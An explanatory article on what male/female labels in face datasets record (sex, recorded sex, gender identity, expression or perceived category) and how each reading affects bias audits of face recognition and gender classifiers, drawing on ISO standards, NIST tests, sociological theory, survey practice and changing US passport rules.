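# Sex and gender labels in face datasets: what they record and how they affect bias audits

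## What a male or female label on a face photograph can mean

A face dataset is a collection of photographs of people's faces, stored with information about each picture or the person in it. Researchers and companies use these datasets to train computer systems that process faces and to test how well the systems work. Each piece of information is a label, such as an identity number, an age, or whether the person wears glasses. Many datasets also have a field with two possible values, male and female. This field is named "sex" in some datasets and "gender" in others, such as the widely used UTKFace, and few dataset authors explain what the value measures. "Male/female label" is a neutral term for the field.

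The label "female" on a celebrity portrait may not record the same fact as the label "female" on a visa photograph, because the pictures and their labels come from very different sources. CelebA, a standard research dataset, holds 202,599 pictures of celebrities from online media. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested face recognition software on mugshots, visa photographs, border crossing photographs and pictures from applications for immigration benefits. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) reports the results for 18.27 million of these images, which came with government metadata on each person's sex and age.

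### Detection, classification and recognition

Face detection, face classification and face recognition are easy to confuse. Face detection finds whether an image contains a face and where it is. Face classification puts a detected face into one of several fixed categories, such as happy or sad. Face recognition determines whether two photographs show the same person. A gender classifier does face classification, taking a face image and outputting male or female. The literature also calls this automatic gender recognition, confusingly, since it is not face recognition.

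In *Fairness through Feedback*, Quaresmini and Zanotti (2025) break gender classification into four steps. The system detects the face and crops the image around it. It then normalizes the crop's size, alignment, brightness and contrast, and removes surroundings such as the neck and background. Next, it extracts numerical features, for instance from the positions of key points on the face. Finally, a classifier trained on labelled examples uses those features to assign one of two gender labels.

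Recognition also starts with detection, but it doesn't need the categories male and female. As Grother and colleagues describe it, a neural network converts the face into a vector, a list of numbers that relate to the person's identity. The system computes a similarity score for two vectors and treats the photographs as a match if the score reaches a threshold set by the operator. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two pictures of one person. Verification makes one such comparison, as when a phone checks its owner's face, while identification searches a whole database for a likely match.

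This difference has caused confusion about the evidence. Grother and colleagues complain that much of the discussion of bias in face recognition cites two studies of gender classifiers, neither of which tested a recognition algorithm.

### How a bias audit uses the label

A bias audit compares a system's error rates or outputs between groups of people. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women each try once to unlock a door with their own face, and the system wrongly rejects 100 of the men and 200 of the women. The false negative rate is 10% for men and 20% for women. The error-rate gap is 10 percentage points, or a factor of two if the auditor divides one rate by the other. ISO/IEC 19795-10 (2024), an international standard for testing biometric systems, uses the same percentages to illustrate both calculations.

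The choice between difference and ratio can change how serious a gap looks. False match rates of 1% and 3% differ by only two percentage points, but one group has three times as many errors per comparison. The threshold also affects the comparison. Most deployed systems apply one fixed threshold to everybody, so Grother and colleagues compare groups at a fixed threshold. An auditor who instead adjusts the threshold until both groups have the same false positive rate removes one of the differences the audit was supposed to find.

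In the door example, the male/female label only sorts people into groups. The system outputs "match" or "no match", and whether that output is right depends on who is standing at the door. NIST's audit used its sex metadata this way and found more false positives among women than men. This was consistent across algorithms and datasets, though the effect was smaller than the one for race. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison for face verification by AI models that process both images and text, grouping people by gender and ethnicity. An audit of face detection would also use the label only for sorting, to count how many faces the detector misses in each group.

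An audit of a gender classifier also uses the label as the correct answer. If the classifier outputs "male" for 50 of 1,000 photographs labelled female, the auditor reports a 5% error rate for women. An error here is a disagreement with the label. The best-known results in the field are error rates of this kind. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 study of commercial gender classifiers, as Quaresmini and Zanotti summarize it, found error rates of up to 34.7% for dark-skinned women and 0.8% for light-skinned men.

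In a recognition audit, a questionable label can put a person in the wrong group, but it cannot change whether the system recognized that person correctly. In an audit of a gender classifier, it can also make a correct output count as an error, or an error count as correct. To call a label questionable, the auditor has to know the construct, which is the attribute the label is meant to capture.

### Five things the label can stand for

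*Sex* means being male or female according to biological traits. *Measuring Sex, Gender Identity, and Sexual Orientation* (2022), a report by the US National Academies, lists these traits as external genitalia, secondary sex characteristics, gonads, chromosomes and hormones. In one person they usually all match the same sex, but some people have intersex traits, which do not fit a single sex, and medical treatment can change some traits later in life. A face photograph directly shows at most secondary sex characteristics, such as a beard.

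*Recorded sex* is the marker on an official document or in an administrative file. It often starts as the sex that medical staff assign at birth, typically after looking only at the genitals. Jurisdictions differ on whether and how a person can change it later. ISO/IEC 5218 (ISO/IEC, 2022) defines numeric codes for exchanging these entries between databases and has no codes for gender identities.

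*Gender identity* is a person's own sense of being a man, a woman or something else, and the way to find it out is to ask them. *Gender expression* is how a person presents through hair, make-up, clothes and manner. Most people present in ways that their society expects of their gender, but Quaresmini and Zanotti stress that expression is not a reliable guide to identity, since a woman may wear her hair short and use no make-up. Both are part of gender in the broad sense, which is the social side of being a man, a woman or another category and also includes roles and norms. A field named "gender" could therefore refer to identity, expression or something else.

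*Perceived category* is what a viewer decides from a person's appearance. It differs from expression, which is something the photographed person does, because it also depends on face shape, lighting, how much of the picture the viewer sees and what the viewer expects men and women to look like. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) interprets CelebA's male/female labels as perceived categories because someone else assigned them based on appearance. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), which adds labels for people to a very large collection of web images, claims more generally that perceived gender is all one can determine from a picture. That seems right for labels based on the picture alone, but it does not apply to datasets whose makers asked the people pictured or copied the labels from their documents.

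Sam, an invented person, has XY chromosomes and typical male anatomy. Sam is nonbinary, which here means identifying as neither a man nor a woman. The local licensing office offers only the markers M and F, and Sam changed the marker to F. In the licence photograph, Sam has long hair and make-up. An annotator, whose job is to label images, sees a tight crop of the face, notices a heavy jaw and picks "male".

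| Reading of the label | What settles it | Value for Sam's photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Chromosomes, anatomy and other biological traits | Male |
| Recorded sex | The marker on the licence | Female |
| Gender identity | Sam's own answer | Neither value fits |
| Gender expression | Hair, make-up, clothes, manner | Female (feminine presentation) |
| Perceived category | The annotator's judgement | Male |

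One dataset could label the photograph male, using the annotator's judgement, and another could label it female, using the licence. Both labels would be correct for what they record. If a gender classifier outputs "male", an auditor would count a success when using the annotator's label but an error when using the licence. A second annotator who saw the uncropped picture might well choose "female", which would also be a correct record of what that viewer perceived.

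The mistake is to report a value for one construct as a value for another. The National Academies panel recommends against this as a general rule of data collection, and its survey examples show how common it is. The US National Health Interview Survey uses the question "Are you male or female?" to measure sex, the Pew Research Center uses it to measure gender, and the General Social Survey has labeled it both ways. Respondents have to guess which is meant, and nobody can tell from the data which one a given person reported.

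### The ISO definitions

In technical report TR 22116, on how demographic factors affect biometric systems, ISO/IEC (2021) define sex as the "state of being male or female as it relates to biological factors", with DNA, anatomy and physiology as examples (clause 3.18). They define gender as "classification as male, female or another category based on social, cultural, or behavioural factors" (clause 3.16). According to the notes to clause 3.16, self-declaration or self-presentation generally determines gender, gender can change over time, and some jurisdictions may require a third party to assess it.

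These definitions separate sex from gender clearly enough, but they do not separate all five readings. Clause 3.16 allows either "self-declaration", which is close to gender identity, or "self-presentation", which is close to gender expression. Perceived category has no separate entry. "Male" and "female" are values for both sex and gender, so the value in a dataset does not show which definition applies.

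Clause 4.3.1 of the report repeats that "sex" and "gender" are distinct terms, but adds that studies of biometric performance usually take a person's gender from identity documents, most of which call the field "sex". By the report's definitions, a table headed "gender" in such a study shows recorded sex.

In clause 5.2.2.1 of standard 19795-10, published in October 2024, ISO/IEC repeat the 2021 definition of sex. They add that exceptions to the usual chromosome patterns complicate a two-way split, and they allow testers to use more categories. They list gender as a social construct, alongside ethnicity and language, which fits the 2021 definition. The wording may still change, because ISO/IEC mark the 2024 edition as due for revision, and their committee registered the revision as a new project in January 2025.

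The 2024 standard added rules for evidence. A tester who includes sex must establish it by DNA analysis or self-report, and must document which. On a plain reading, neither a passport marker nor an annotator's impression qualifies. Self-report still leaves the label ambiguous, because a person who ticks "female" on a form may be reporting anatomy, a document or an identity. The National Academies panel found the same ambiguity in surveys.

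The standard also advises testers not to infer group membership from the biometric sample itself, for example by assigning gender from a face image. If a tester guesses people's groups partly from the width of their faces, and a lens distorts some of the pictures, the distortion can affect both the guessed group and the recognition score. The audit will then show a link between group and accuracy that the lens produced. This advice is a reason to avoid perceived-category labels in recognition audits, at least where the annotator saw the same picture that the system processed. It does not cover gender classifiers, because the standard excludes gender estimation.

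### How often the readings disagree

For most people all five readings give the same value. Estimates of the exceptions depend on which two readings one compares.

Transgender people's gender identity differs from the sex they were assigned at birth. The Williams Institute's *How Many Adults and Youth Identify as Transgender in the United States?* (2025) estimates that 2.8 million people aged 13 and over are transgender, which is about 1% of that age group according to Catholic News Agency. Roughly a third of the transgender adults are nonbinary, so neither "male" nor "female" would match their identity. The National Academies panel cites an estimate that 1.7% of people have an intersex trait, which is a broad category. Most of these people are born with genitals that look male or female, and visibly ambiguous genitals occur in about 1 in 2,000 births.

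Perceived category may differ from the other readings more often than either of those figures suggests. In the 2023 European Social Survey, interviewers coded each respondent as male or female and separately asked respondents to describe themselves. Trans Safety Network (2026), an advocacy group, compared the answers. In Germany and Iceland, the two agreed for everyone who chose "a man" or "a woman". In Austria, interviewers coded 6.5% of self-described women as male and 1.3% of self-described men as female. The group argues that there are too few transgender people to produce mismatches on that scale, so interviewers must mostly have misjudged people who are not transgender.

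The arithmetic behind that argument is sound. Among 10,000 people of whom 100 are transgender, misjudging every transgender person would give 100 mismatches, while misjudging just 2% of everyone else would give 198. The Austrian figure of 6.5% is more doubtful, and is probably closer to an upper limit than to an estimate, because the data don't distinguish interviewers who pressed the wrong key from those who misjudged a face. But Trans Safety Network also cites a 1998 laboratory study in which people judged photographs of young white adults with about 95% accuracy, which makes a misjudgement rate of a few percent believable for photographs.

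A mismatch in a few percent of labels matters much more when the gap is one percentage point than when it is 34. Even a small share of mismatched labels could account for a large share of the measured errors if the faces that annotators misjudge are often the same ones that a gender classifier gets "wrong". Only error rates for the people whose faces annotators misjudge can show whether that happens.

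## How sociologists separate sex, gender and the category other people see

An annotator who marks a face "female" is making a judgment that people make about strangers all day. Sociologists have written about this judgment since the 1960s, and some call the result a "sex category" to distinguish it from both sex and gender. The term builds on an older distinction between sex and gender, which began in the 1950s as a way to describe a small group of patients.

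### The clinic and the women's movement

In the first half of the twentieth century, scholars used "gender" mainly as a grammatical term. Haig (2004), in *The Inexorable Rise of Gender and the Decline of Sex*, searched more than 30 million academic article titles for the two words. He found 1,685 science titles with "sex" and five with "gender" from 1945 to 1959. Three of the five were about grammar. The sexologist John Money wrote the other two, one of them with colleagues.

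John Money studied people born with intersex traits. Some of them clearly lived as men or as women although their genitals fitted neither description, and he had no word for how they lived that did not also describe their anatomy. In 1955 he introduced the term "gender role" for everything a person says or does to show that they have the status of boy or man, girl or woman. He could then compare gender role with each biological trait. In all but three of his cases, gender role matched the sex in which the patient was raised, and he and his colleagues later reported that upbringing predicted it better than chromosomes, gonads or hormones did.

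Money thought that biology and upbringing both shape gender role, though many readers concluded that upbringing matters more than biology. He compared gender role to a native language, which a child is biologically ready to learn, picks up from its surroundings, and can't easily replace later. The distinction between sex and gender doesn't depend on this theory. Someone who thinks hormones have far more influence than Money allowed still needs separate words for the hormones and the behaviour.

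The psychoanalyst Robert Stoller and Ralph Greenson introduced the term "gender identity" at a congress in 1963. Stoller distinguished it from gender role: in his later wording, gender identity starts with the awareness of belonging to one sex and not the other, while gender role is the behaviour a person displays to others. He also separated sex from gender more sharply than Money had, treating sex as biological and gender as mostly cultural.

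Social scientists took over the vocabulary for a different purpose. In 1972 the sociologist Ann Oakley defined sex as the biological differences between male and female, and gender as "a matter of culture", in a passage that Christine Delphy's *Rethinking Sex and Gender* quotes. Delphy traces the concept of gender to the older one of "sex roles". Oakley recalls in *Times Higher Education* that "sex roles" was the closest term available in the 1960s and that people kept confusing it with sexuality. She wanted a language for what society did to women. When one word covered both anatomy and social position, it was hard to ask whether women's position at work or in the home followed from their anatomy.

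The anthropologist Gayle Rubin's 1975 essay "The Traffic in Women" proposed a "sex/gender system", the set of arrangements by which a society turns biological sexuality into products of human activity. Kinship was her main example. She was responding to Marxist writers, who she thought had useful things to say about housework and wages but a weak grasp of sex and gender. In *Sexual Traffic* (Rubin and Butler, 1994), a conversation with the philosopher Judith Butler, she describes a political circle in which some people expected women's oppression to disappear after the workers' revolution. Rubin also warns against assuming that whatever is social must be easy to change and, like Money, compares gender to a first language.

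Scholars took years to agree on how to use "sex" and "gender". Haig cites a book by the sociologist Janet Chafetz, which contrasted innate gender with learned sex roles in its 1974 edition and innate sex with learned gender roles in its 1978 edition. Feminist scholars then converged on the 1978 usage, and "gender" became more common than "sex" in social science titles in 1990.

By then many other writers were using "gender" as a plain synonym for sex. The title of a 1977 article, for example, refers to the influence of "gender and castration" on how rats process morphine, where the word clearly means sex rather than a social role in Oakley's sense. Scientists gave Haig several reasons for preferring "gender" in biological contexts, including sympathy with feminism and a wish to avoid suggesting copulation. He concludes that when "gender" appears in the title of a natural science article,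 readers can now infer almost nothing about what the author thinks causes a difference. The same caution applies to a "gender" column in a technical dataset, because its creator may have chosen the word only to be polite.

### How viewers decide

Clinicians and Oakley said little about the observer. In *Gender* (1978), Kessler and McKenna focused on the observer. They worked in ethnomethodology, the study of the everyday methods people use to make sense of social life. They called the process of identifying others as male or female "gender attribution", and later researchers have used pictures to study it. *The interactional organization of the gender attribution process* (Speer, 2005), for instance, analysed how people in interviews and group discussions commented on a series of gendered images.

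Kessler and McKenna observed that people treat genitals as the real sign of being male or female, yet classify strangers without hesitation even though they almost never see a stranger's genitals. In one of their examples, a child looks at a picture of someone in a suit and tie and explains that it is a man "because he has a pee-pee". The child infers from the suit that the person is a man and therefore has a penis, then offers the penis as evidence that he is a man. Adults do much the same, and so, presumably, do annotators.

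To find out which cues matter, Kessler and McKenna drew a human figure with a neutral face and laid transparent sheets over it, each adding a feature such as long hair, narrow hips, breasts, body hair, a penis or a vulva. According to *Sex/Gender Attribution* (Federici, Lepri and D'Urzo, 2021), the study used 96 figures and asked 960 adults whether the figure was male or female, how sure they were, and what would change it into something else. Adding a penis raised the share of "male" answers from 69% to 96%. Adding a vulva had no comparable effect on "female" answers. Kessler and McKenna summarized the result as a rule that viewers seemed to follow: "See someone as female only when you cannot see them as male."

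Two replications support the asymmetry. Wenzlaff, Briken and Dekker (2018), in *If there's a penis, it's most likely a man*, showed digital versions of the drawings to 40 people. When a figure had a penis but was otherwise female, 75% called it male. When a figure had a vulva but was otherwise male, 55% called it female. That gap is only eight people, which would be weak evidence on its own. Federici and colleagues showed composites of two real nude photographs to 592 adults at an Italian university campus. Viewers answered "male" for 86.3% of the pictures with a penis and "female" for 66.9% of the pictures with a vulva. The whole set had as many mostly female figures as mostly male ones, but 60.1% of answers were "male".

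The results on faces are more relevant here because face datasets don't contain nudes. Federici and colleagues compared 15 pictures that combined a female face with one to four other female features and 15 that did the same with a male face. Viewers answered "female" 66.2% of the time when the face was female and "male" 74.2% of the time when it was male. Those percentages imply that the odds of a "female" answer were between five and six times higher with a female face than with a male one, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's report that a male face was about 1,000 times more effective. Federici and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Simpkins, who showed people photographs of parts of real faces. Those viewers, too, answered "male" disproportionately often, and 99% of their answers were male or female, including most of the answers from nonbinary viewers.

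If the rule holds for ordinary portraits, annotators should mistake women for men more often than men for women. The Austrian interviewers in the 2023 European Social Survey did code self-described women as male more often than self-described men as female. Interviewers from one country provide only limited evidence, though, and most portraits contain far fewer conflicting cues than the figures in these experiments. Still, it would be unwise to assume that annotators' mistakes cancel out between the two groups.

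The researchers disagree about why the asymmetry exists. Kessler and McKenna attribute it to a culture that treats male as the default. Federici and colleagues add an evolutionary explanation, that mistaking a dangerous man for a woman was more harmful than mistaking a woman for a man. Neither experiment can distinguish between these explanations, and which one is right makes little difference for labelling.

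### West and Zimmerman's three terms

*Doing Gender* (West and Zimmerman, 1987) replaced the two-way distinction between sex and gender with three terms, adding one for the viewer's judgement. West and Zimmerman had taught the two-way distinction in the early 1970s, and their students were understandably confused, because the biological criteria for sex sometimes conflicted and gender seemed much less like something people achieve than the lectures implied.

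*Sex* is the classification of people as female or male by agreed biological criteria, such as genitals at birth or a chromosome test before birth. *Sex category* is the classification people use in everyday life. People claim membership in a category through dress, hair and other signs, and others normally accept the claim without checking the biological criteria. *Gender* is the activity of managing one's conduct in light of what others expect from a member of that category. This is narrower than the usual sense of "gender", which also includes identity.

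West and Zimmerman use the case of Agnes, which the sociologist Harold Garfinkel published in 1967, to distinguish sex, sex category and gender. Her family had raised her as a boy. She began living as a woman at 17 and had genital surgery several years later. Before the operation she did not meet the biological criteria for being female, so her sex, in their terms, was male. Her sex category was female, because the people she met judged from her appearance that she was a woman. Her gender was a skill she had to learn. From her fiancé's criticisms of other women, for example, she learned that she should not sunbathe on the front lawn or insist on having her own way. If she had done these things, people would have found her odd or unfeminine, but they would not necessarily have thought she was a man.

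An annotator's label for a portrait does not record sex, because the annotator applies no biological criterion. No chromosome test or birth examination is available, and a beard or a heavy jaw is only a clue to what such a test might show.

The label does not record gender in West and Zimmerman's sense either. A photograph shows traces of conduct, such as make-up or a pose, but the annotator isn't asked whether the person behaves as a woman is expected to. A woman with a shaved head and a mechanic's overalls may strike the annotator as unfeminine and still get the label "female". West and Zimmerman argue that people in general can see a woman as unfeminine and still see her as female.

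Labeling a face closely resembles sex categorization, which West and Zimmerman describe using the sociologist Harvey Sacks's "if-can" test. If you can see someone as a member of a category, you put them there unless something obvious rules it out. You don't have to complete a checklist first. This explains how annotators can label thousands of faces quickly and feel sure of nearly all of them, and why their confidence is weak evidence that a label matches the person's sex or identity.

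The test sometimes fails. West and Zimmerman quote a customer who could not tell whether a computer salesperson was a man or a woman, even after considering facial hair, chest, shoulders, hands, voice and the way the person treated her. The uncertainty disturbed her. Of these clues, an annotator working from a tight crop of the face would have only facial hair. An annotator given only two options has to choose one even when unsure, and the finished dataset will show the same "male" or "female" as for an easy case.

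The concept of sex category doesn't fit these labels perfectly, because in everyday life a person claims a category and other people uphold it, often over years. Someone in a photograph can't correct a viewer's mistake the way they could correct a shop assistant who calls them "sir", and they may not know that the label exists. A male/female label made this way therefore records how one viewer categorized a person on one occasion, from whatever the picture showed. "Perceived category" is a plainer name for that, and it avoids the inconsistency of the older terms. Kessler and McKenna call the viewer's judgement *gender* attribution, while West and Zimmerman call its result a *sex* category, so a dataset author could cite one or the other to justify labelling the same column "gender" or "sex".

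### Whether sex is itself social

These distinctions treat sex as fixed, but several theorists deny that it is. Butler (1998), in *Subjects of Sex/Gender/Desire*, notes that the distinction between sex and gender was meant to dispute the idea that biology is destiny. Butler reasons that if gender is the meaning a culture gives to a sexed body, then a given sex need not lead to a particular gender, and there need not be only two genders. Butler then asks whether sex is anatomical, chromosomal or hormonal, and how scientists came to divide it into two. If those choices have a history, then perhaps sex "is as culturally constructed as gender", in which case the distinction collapses.

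In 1978, Kessler and McKenna had already written of "gender chromosomes" and "gender hormones" to stress that even the division into two is something people do. In a 2000 retrospective, which Haig quotes, they ask why biology should be important enough to get its own word.

The biologist Anne Fausto-Sterling argues in *Sexing the Body* (2000) that labelling someone a man or a woman is a social decision, which scientific knowledge can inform but not settle. In later work on bones, she argues that diet, exercise and exposure to sunlight all affect bone density and can differ between women and men for social reasons, so a measured difference in bone may be partly a product of gender. In *Beyond a Catalogue of Differences* (2012), Kristen Springer and colleagues apply similar reasoning to health research. Because a comparison of women with men usually mixes biological and social causes, they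 write "sex/gender" and ask researchers to identify the mechanism behind a difference before calling it biological. Haig also noticed that a clean split between sex and gender left no word for differences whose cause is unknown or mixed, and the combined term provides one.

Other researchers, by contrast, treat sex as a distinct biological variable. Aditi Bhargava and colleagues defended that view in a 2021 statement for the Endocrine Society, a body of hormone researchers, and they hold that nobody should use "sex" and "gender" interchangeably. The best argument for this view is based on reproduction.

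Biologists define males as organisms that produce small, mobile reproductive cells and females as organisms that produce large ones. The definition also applies to plants and fish, which have no culture that could construct sex. People may choose which traits to count as sex, and may disagree about unusual cases, without having created the traits, just as astronomers reclassified Pluto in 2006 without changing Pluto itself.

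This answers the strong claim that culture produces the division between the sexes, but not the weaker claim that people decide how to classify an individual whose traits conflict. West and Zimmerman already accept the weaker claim when they define sex by agreed biological criteria. Critics of the separate variable also need it in practice. Money could report that gender role followed upbringing more closely than chromosomes only because he recorded the two separately. But Springer and colleagues are right that most human datasets contain no such separate measurements, and a "female" column alone cannot supply them.

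### What surveys should ask

Survey researchers have argued for years about how to word questions on sex and gender. West and Zimmerman mention a researcher who decides a respondent's "gender" from the sound of their voice on the telephone. Annotators who label face photographs make the same kind of judgement from a person's appearance.

In *New Categories Are Not Enough* (2015), the sociologists Laurel Westbrook and Aliya Saperstein examined the questionnaires and manuals of four of the largest and longest-running US surveys. They found practices that treated sex and gender as synonyms, as obvious to an interviewer, and as unchanging. Adding answer options does not correct these assumptions. Their criticism implies that a data collector should ask respondents directly, record sex and gender separately, and ask again in later rounds of a long study.

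A 2022 US National Academies panel recommends two questions for surveys that need to identify transgender people. One asks what sex the respondent was assigned at birth, on the original birth certificate. The other asks for the respondent's current gender and offers answers beyond female and male. If a study needs only one of the two, the panel recommends asking about gender by default. It recommends collecting data on sex as a biological variable only where sex traits matter, as in medical screening, and collecting gender as well.

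The British sociologist Alice Sullivan favours the opposite default. She argued in *Sex and the Census* (2020) that surveys should not merge sex with gender identity, and a review she led for the UK government, published in 2025, recommends collecting data on sex by default. Respondents would give their biological sex as "male" or "female", and any question on gender identity would be separate. Her case is strongest for small groups. Suppose a court system convicts 980 men and 20 women of an offence, and its files list 10 of those men as women. The recorded number of women rises by 50%, while the recorded number of men falls by about 1%.

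Opponents of recording sex at birth by default object that it can force transgender people to disclose something private. They can also question its relevance, since the sex on a birth certificate is a poor indicator of the current hormone levels of someone who has had medical treatment, and of how employers or strangers treat that person. Both objections are stronger for some studies than for others. A study of discrimination in shops needs to measure what shop assistants perceive, which neither Sullivan's question nor the panel's would do.

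Despite the tone of their debate, both sides agree that the question should name one concept and that the answer should come from the respondent or a record. A team that recruits volunteers for a face dataset can follow either side's approach, but a team that collects pictures from the web usually has nobody to ask, so it can't choose between them.

### What to write beside the label

The literature suggests fairly clearly that the second team should name the construct and say who assigned the value. "Perceived category, chosen by one annotator from the cropped face, with no option for unsure" gives both pieces of information, which "Gender: male/female" omits, and also lets an auditor know how much the annotator could see. If the values came from passports, the entry should read "recorded sex, copied from the document". If volunteers answered a question, the documentation should include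 its exact wording, because "Are you male or female?" could be asking about sex or gender.

Butler and Bhargava could both accept these descriptions, because agreeing that an annotator looked at a picture and chose a label doesn't commit either of them to a view about the nature of sex. They would still disagree about whether there is a biological fact that the annotator might get wrong. The literature also doesn't settle whether the column heading should be "sex" or "gender", whether two values are enough, or whether a perceived category is the right construct for a given audit. An auditor who wants to know how a system treats people whom strangers see as women has good reason to use a perceived category, but one who wants to study the effects of anatomy needs data that annotators can't provide.

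## Where the labels in face datasets come from

Most creators of face datasets have not documented who assigned their male/female labels or what that person looked at. In *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020) collected 277 papers on facial analysis from 2014 to 2019 and read the documentation of 92 image datasets mentioned in them. They found no information about race or gender for 34 datasets, and only totals, such as the percentage of women, for another 25. The remaining 33 had labels on individual pictures. All of these labelled gender (the survey counts fields called "sex" as gender), and 15 also labelled race.

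Scheuerman and colleagues found a description of how the gender labels were assigned for only 4 of those 33. Only two of the four, IBM's Diversity in Faces and the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, also gave a source for their gender categories. Four is probably a slight undercount, because the same paper quotes the creators of the 10k US Adult Faces dataset explaining that twelve online workers labelled each face for attributes including gender, and notes that the Indian Movie Face Database took gender from the film website IMDb. Counting both would give 6 of 33, or 18% instead of 12%.

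There is little evidence of a general improvement since then. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, surveyed 226 datasets that fairness researchers had used between 2014 and June 2021. They concluded that the field has a "documentation debt", meaning that information about datasets is missing or doesn't reach the people who use them. Their best example is German Credit, a table of loan applicants. Many fairness papers use it to compare men with women, although existing documentation shows that nobody can reliably recover the applicants' sex from the data. Fabris and colleagues wrote short descriptions of all 226 datasets, with feedback from 79 curators and other experts. Their survey covers text and tables as well as pictures, so it can't show whether the documentation of face datasets got better or worse. Several face datasets published since 2021 do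 explain their labels well, but their creators built them for fairness research.

### Official records

The largest tests use labels from government files. The four photograph collections in NIST's 2019 audit cover 8.49 million people, and each came with a sex field. This field gives recorded sex, the value an agency entered for its own purposes, such as issuing a visa or booking a suspect. Researchers later receive that value with the picture.

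It is still unclear how the value got into the file. A booking officer could copy it from a driving licence, ask the suspect, or look at them, and the entry would not show which. Grother and colleagues explain in their summary why country of birth can stand in for race in some of their data, and they limit that analysis to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration. The summary describes sex only as metadata that came with the photographs.

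Records can also have more values for sex than an audit uses. ISO/IEC note in their 2021 technical report that the sex field on most government documents allows "undefined" as well as male and female. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, which continues the 2019 audit, reports error rates for five age groups, five regions and two sexes. Anyone who calculates error rates for two sexes from documents that allow a third value has to leave some people out or put them in one of the two groups.

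In NIST's tests the label also determines which photographs the system compares. To measure false matches, NIST pairs pictures of two different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, because people who resemble each other are harder to tell apart. Grother and colleagues cite a study in which matching people on age, sex and race raised the false positive rate about a hundredfold compared with random pairs.

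Wrong entries therefore add some easy pairs to the test. If 1% of the people in the "female" group are men entered there by mistake, about 2% of the pairs in that group contain a man and a woman. Even if none of those pairs produced a false match, the test would still find about 98 false matches for every 100 it would have found without the errors. Grother and colleagues found false positive rates two to five times higher for women than for men in verification, so clerical errors on this scale could neither create nor hide the gap.

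Researchers sometimes replace a record with their own judgement. The MORPH dataset consists of photographs from public records, and 33 people in it had conflicting entries for race. Scheuerman and colleagues report that MORPH's creators settled these cases by taking the most common entry, by looking at the pictures until most of the team agreed, or by choosing "Other". This is a reasonable way to clean a file, but if a team did the same with a sex field, some entries would change from recorded sex to perceived category, and users could not tell which ones unless the team marked them.

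### How the meaning of a US passport marker changed

Even an accurate record can change meaning when the law changes. The sex marker on US passports is an example, although none of NIST's four collections consists of US passport photographs. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson describes the earlier rules in her dissent in the Supreme Court case *Trump v. Orr* (2025). From 1992, applicants who wanted a marker different from their sex at birth had to submit evidence of surgery. From 2010, a doctor's statement that they had received clinical treatment for gender transition was enough.

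The State Department dropped the medical requirement in June 2021, according to the National Center for Transgender Equality's *Know Your Rights*. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOS recalls Foreign Affairs Manual section allowing self certification of gender* records that applicants could then choose M or F even if it didn't match their other documents. From 11 April 2022, they could also choose X, for "unspecified or another gender identity", according to Pinedale Online's *US Passports can now use X for gender marker* (2022).

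On 20 January 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14168, *Defending Women From Gender Ideology Extremism and Restoring Biological Truth* (Federal Register, 2025), directing the government to recognize two unchangeable sexes and to make passports, visas and other identity documents match. Two days later the State Department stopped issuing passports with X markers and began to require an M or F that matches the holder's sex at birth.

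Seven transgender and nonbinary people sued, and a federal judge in Massachusetts blocked the new rule for six of them in April 2025 and for a much larger group in June. The department then resumed issuing chosen markers to people the order covered. On 6 November 2025 the Supreme Court let the government enforce its rule while the case continues, so the rule could change again. The American Civil Liberties Union, which represents the plaintiffs, says in its September 2026 case summary, *Orr v. Trump*, that the two sides are exchanging evidence in the trial court and will continue until at least spring 2027.

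| Passport issued | What an applicant needed for a marker other than sex at birth | What an "F" can mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 to 2010 | Evidence of surgery | Female at birth, or changed after surgery |
| 2010 to mid-2021 | A doctor's statement about clinical treatment | Female at birth, or changed after treatment |
| Mid-2021 to January 2025 | Only the applicant's own choice | The holder chose "female" |
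| Since January 2025 | Not available, except under the court orders of 2025 | Female at birth, according to the documents |

A woman whose birth certificate lists her as male and who has had no medical treatment would have received an M in March 2020. Even with no change in her face, she could have chosen F or X in March 2023 and would have received an M again in March 2026.

An adult passport lasts ten years, and under the State Department's *Sex Markers in Passports*, existing passports generally stay valid until they expire or the holder replaces them. A collection of adult passports valid in December 2026 would therefore mix markers from three sets of rules, and an auditor would need the date of issue to tell them apart. Most people would get the same letter under all three, so the overall comparison of men with women would hardly change. But in a study of transgender travellers, the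 date of issue could determine which group a person is counted in.

The current passport marker is still recorded sex, despite the order's biological language. Trump defines "female" there as belonging, at conception, to the sex that produces the large reproductive cell. A passport officer cannot observe that, so the State Department relies on the applicant's documents and its own records of earlier passports. Aleksandra Vaca, who writes an advocacy newsletter, quotes the department's manual in *Trump's State Department Admits to Investigating All Passport Applicants*. Under the manual, officers do no extra research unless something indicates an earlier change of marker, and they resolve requests for a different marker by the "preponderance of the evidence". In practice the officer copies an older entry, which is usually based on someone's observation of a newborn.

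Trump's order also requires agencies to write "sex" and not "gender" in their policies and documents. An agency could comply by renaming a database column without changing the values already in it, including any that applicants chose for themselves between 2021 and 2025. The new column name would then not reliably describe what the older rows contain.

The rules now also differ between files about the same traveller. The State Department's cable to visa offices, *25 State 11402* (2025), requires the sex on a visa to match the holder's sex at birth, so a visitor can have F in a foreign passport and M on the US visa inside it. Stohr reports in *US Supreme Court Backs Trump on Passport Sex Designations* that airlines must ignore an X on a passport and record the passenger as male or female. Face datasets built from visa files and from passports could therefore label the same person's sex differently,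 even without clerical errors.

The justices disagreed about what the sex marker on a passport is for. The majority compare sex at birth to country of birth, a historical fact that the government merely attests to. Jackson argues that a passport's purpose is to identify its bearer, which in her view depends on their current gender identity. The disagreement is relevant to face datasets because a marker that records a fact about someone's birth may poorly describe how they look in the photograph next to it.

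### Names, titles and web profiles

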